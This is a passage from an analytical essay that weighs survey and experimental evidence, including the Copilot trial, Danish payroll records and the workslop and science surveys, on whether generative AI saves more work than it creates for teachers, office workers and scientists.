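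Oral exams are hard to scale to large classes and place extra demands on faculty, as eWeek's *Colleges Turn to Oral and Handwritten Exams as AI Disrupts Assessments* points out. A 20-minute exam for each of 150 students takes 50 hours. But if the exam replaces an essay that would have taken 20 minutes to grade, the total hardly changes. The problem is then mostly scheduling, since a teacher can grade essays at any hour but has to meet students one at a time. Panagiotis Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University's business school, had an AI voice agent conduct the oral final, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. That could save a lot of examining time, although someone still has to set up the system and handle complaints.

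### Time that teachers save

AI also saves teachers time, and workload surveys are the best evidence against Bogost's claim, as it applies to education, that AI creates more work than it saves. D2L's *The AI Paradox*, which draws on the 2025 edition of the Tyton survey, reports that among instructors who use generative AI daily, 36% said it had reduced their workload and 26% said it had increased it. Instructors value it most for grading, lesson planning and accessibility.

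Among all instructors, however, 38% said AI had increased their workload and only 11% said it had reduced it, according to D2L's *Instructor Workload*. These answers include time spent on policing. Instructors most often attributed the increase to cheating concerns (71%), followed by redesigning assessments (61%) and learning to use AI tools (47%). D2L sells AI teaching tools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the burden.

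The survey doesn't show how many hours anyone gained or lost. An instructor who loses ten minutes a week counts the same as one who loses a day, so a minority with large savings could in principle outweigh the rest. The daily users may also differ from their colleagues in ways that have little to do with AI, such as teaching subjects with fewer essays to check for AI use. And a survey that asks only how much time a tool saves would miss the time instructors spend policing students' use of it. A teacher could truthfully report saving two hours on quiz questions in a week when a misconduct case took four.

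More recent evidence is less clear. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, surveyed 438 faculty and staff in March 2026. Its report, *The Impact of AI on Learning Assessment*, says "It depends" whether AI makes teaching harder or easier.

The 2025 survey somewhat supports Bogost's claim of a net increase in work for teachers, but doesn't prove it. A total for colleges would also have to include students, who save many hours when ChatGPT writes their essays. But those hours may not count as savings, because teachers assign essays so that students will do the work of writing them.

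## Office work: time saved and work added

The net claim, that generative AI adds more work than it saves, is easiest to test in offices, where economists have been measuring its effects since 2023. The sum to work out is:

*net time saved = time saved on tasks − time checking one's own AI output − time checking other people's − time spent meeting new rules*

If the answer is negative, Bogost is right. None of the main studies measured all four amounts for the same people, so any total has to combine results from several studies.

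Working hours alone can't show whether AI saved time or added work. Someone who uses AI to save two hours on email and spends them writing a report works as long as before but gets more done, so the two hours still count as saved. But if a manager demanded the report because AI had freed up the time, the employee may reasonably feel that AI created more work.

### Copilot in Office

Bogost gave even odds that AI in Microsoft Office would create new demands. Microsoft's own researchers ran the best test of this with Copilot, the AI assistant the company sells as part of Office. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms randomly chose half of 7,137 workers to get Copilot, and Microsoft's software logged the time each worker spent on email, in meetings and in Word.

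Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours. Many people rarely used it, and the researchers estimate that those who used it in at least half the weeks saved 3.6 hours. Regular users replied to about as many email threads as before, so the savings didn't come simply from ignoring email. They also spent about 50 minutes less on email outside working hours, the kind of work Bogost complained about in 2013.

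Copilot made less difference to documents and meetings. Documents with several authors took about nine days to finish instead of twelve, but time spent in Word didn't change significantly. Workers used Copilot most in meetings, yet spent as long in them as before. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that people may move more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings when meetings become more effective.

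This is good evidence against the Office forecast, because the firms assigned Copilot at random and the results didn't depend on workers remembering how long tasks took. The email figure also includes some checking, since time spent correcting Copilot's drafts in Outlook counts as email time. But the experiment provides little evidence about the time spent checking other people's output, because only about 12% of a typical participant's close colleagues had Copilot. If those colleagues did send longer, worse emails, workers with and without Copilot would both have had to read them, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the extra time.

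### Danish payroll records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied a much broader group. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations including accountants, teachers, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT came out. They found no difference in pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users.

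Users saved an average of 3% of their work time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). But 85% of users said they put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure, which helps explain why their hours didn't fall.

The payroll result makes a large increase in users' paid hours unlikely. It is weaker evidence about unpaid evening work, which payroll records would probably miss, and about work that fell equally on users and non-users.

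The survey also asked about new work, and the answers support Bogost's more modest claims. Among users whose employers had not promoted chatbots, 8% had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers had promoted them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

In a representative survey, 4% of people who had never used a chatbot reported new workloads because of AI. Among teachers, 10% did, and they mostly described monitoring and responding to students' AI use. This is the spillover Bogost predicted, though few non-users reported it. The survey didn't show how many hours the new tasks took.

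### The workslop survey

The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab tried to measure the time people spend on other people's AI output. They use "workslop" for output that looks polished but is unhelpful, low-quality or off the mark. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,004 American desk workers, although a footnote on the same page gives the number as 1,150. About 40% believed they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that dealing with each instance took an hour and 51 minutes. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, cite a monthly total of 3.4 hours.

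Recipients would have spent most of that time even if the sender had done the work themselves. BetterUp says that dealing with workslop took only about 20 minutes longer than it would have in that case, and one of the researchers made the same comparison in AB magazine. At 3.4 hours a month, a recipient deals with roughly two instances, so the extra time is about 40 minutes a month. The total should also include the time the sender saves. If a sender saves an hour and a colleague loses 20 minutes, the firm saves 40 minutes overall, though the colleague has good reason to be annoyed.

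I would be cautious about all of these numbers.

Respondents had to remember how long they spent and guess whether a colleague had used AI. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in a large figure, since the page presenting the survey promotes the company's platform as a fix. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) also points out that employees were producing bad memos and slide decks long before AI.

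Even at face value, the workslop estimate is smaller than recent estimates of the time AI saves. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week, including 9% who said it saved at least eight. Those minimums alone average 58 minutes a week across all workers, including those who never use AI. BetterUp's full 3.4 hours a month, spread over all desk workers, comes to about 19 minutes a week.

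That leaves about 39 minutes a week. The net claim is true only if the average worker loses more time than that to new rules and to any checking of their own AI output that they hadn't already subtracted. The comparison is crude because the surveys covered different groups in different years and people may exaggerate how much time AI saves them. Still, it suggests the net claim is probably wrong for American workers on average.

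Bogost's argument could easily be right for many individuals. The 9% who save the most time account for over half of all hours saved. The 55% of workers who don't use AI regularly can still receive workslop.

### Taking on more

AI can also lengthen the working day by making it easier to do more. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's business school, studied a 200-person American technology company from April to December 2025 (dates from Willison 2026, a note on their initial findings). Ye observed people at work and conducted more than 40 interviews.

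Ye told Laura Counts, who interviewed her for the business school, that work intensified in three ways. Employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several tasks going at once, with AI working in the background. Often nobody had asked them to do this. Employees described a sense of momentum while using AI, but some felt busier and less able to disconnect when they looked back on their work as a whole.

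This closely resembles hyperemployment, but it isn't the checking work Bogost predicted in 2023. It also doesn't show that the added work took more time than AI saved, since the employees were producing more and the researchers didn't report hours. One technology company with broad access to AI may not be typical.

Other evidence suggests that the extra work doesn't always stay voluntary. Among workers who told Lazer and colleagues that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. AI may not have caused the whole difference, since demanding employers may adopt it sooner. But a software professional quoted in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study, said AI had raised expectations: "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". Others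 in that study said AI had made their work easier.

### How savings can lengthen a queue

Scientists report some of the largest time savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found an average saving of nearly seven hours a week. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. The sample came from online panels and may include too many frequent AI users, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Google also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells AI.

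The researchers asked scientists about the time they spent checking their own AI output, which most studies of time savings leave out. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five hours.

These scientists can save time even as their backlogs grow. Suppose a lab comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. AI then helps it come up with twenty in less time, and speeds up data analysis enough to test twelve. Each task now takes less time, but the backlog grows by eight hypotheses a month.

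*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, to this kind of limit. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 90% of a ten-hour job ten times faster, and the remaining hour is human checking, the job now takes 1.9 hours, and checking is more than half of it instead of a tenth. Someone doing this job could feel that they do little except check AI's work, even though AI has saved them about eight hours. If their employer then asks for five times as many of these jobs, they will be back to nearly ten hours of work, five of them spent checking.

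Better AI may not remove the bottleneck. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that more capable models can help researchers check things but can also give them more to check, as happened to curl's maintainers. But a lab can leave a hypothesis untested without harming anyone, while Stenberg can't safely ignore a report of a real vulnerability. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, but he suspects many are worth considering. If so, the growing list may be more a sign of success than a burden.

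### Rules about AI

Clarkesworld's declarations are an example of the paperwork Bogost forecast. The Danish survey found people doing other administrative work because of AI. Legal professionals described writing usage policies. Ethics and compliance tasks were especially common among workers whose employers had trained them to use chatbots.

But many employers encourage AI use instead of policing it. In the Danish survey, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% allowed it, and only 6% prohibited it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention that the e-commerce company Shopify now treats AI use as a baseline expectation of its staff. A company with that rule has little reason to demand a report on which parts of a document a person wrote.

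This supports the objection, raised under Joyner's post, that most businesses won't care who wrote a routine document. But they still need the document to be right, and recipients may find it hard to tell which documents need a closer look. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research showing that people who disclose their AI use can lose their coworkers' trust and seem less competent, which gives them a reason not to disclose it.

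### If AI does the whole job

Bogost's essay ends by predicting that people will work for AI. Joyner added in Outside the Beltway, "That's assuming the AI doesn't simply replace you." If AI can do entire jobs and check its own work, people may have much less left to do.

This objection is more serious now than in 2023. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, AI can write a proof in a form that software can check against formal rules. A person still has to confirm that the AI proved the intended statement, but that takes far less time than checking every step.

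Most office work has no equivalent of a proof checker. One AI can review another's market analysis, but *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) argues that agreement among AI models isn't independent verification. Models that learned from much of the same text may well make the same mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues used three models from different companies to check how they had categorized their interviews. Two of the researchers then reviewed every decision the models reached by majority vote, so the AI check gave people more to review. About 95% of the researchers' original choices were kept. A business might skip the human review, which would be reasonable if mistakes were rare and cheap to fix.

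*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI in payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

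It isn't clear how much of the gap AI caused. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but it wasn't driven by the workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Their data stop in December 2024, when AI agents were much weaker, so they can't rule out a larger effect since then.

Replacing workers with AI could also reduce the total amount of human work while adding to the work of those who remain. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent instead of hiring a full-time junior analyst, and a senior analyst spends five hours a week checking the results. The firm needs 35 fewer hours of human work a week, but the senior analyst has five more. The claim that AI adds work overall would then be false for the firm, though Bogost's prediction would describe the senior analyst's job quite well.

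Bogost has more recently questioned whether saving time is the right goal. *Focusing on "the Experience of Doing Things"* (Fetty, 2026) reports his remarks at a New York Academy of Sciences symposium in July 2026, where he said that people had become stuck in an "efficiency loop" and now had "efficiency machines" that help keep them there. He wanted people to make room for invention, thinking and creativity even as they use the machines, and he doubted that producing scientific papers as fast as possible was the best way forward. He was answering audience questions about AI in general, not revisiting his 2023 forecasts.
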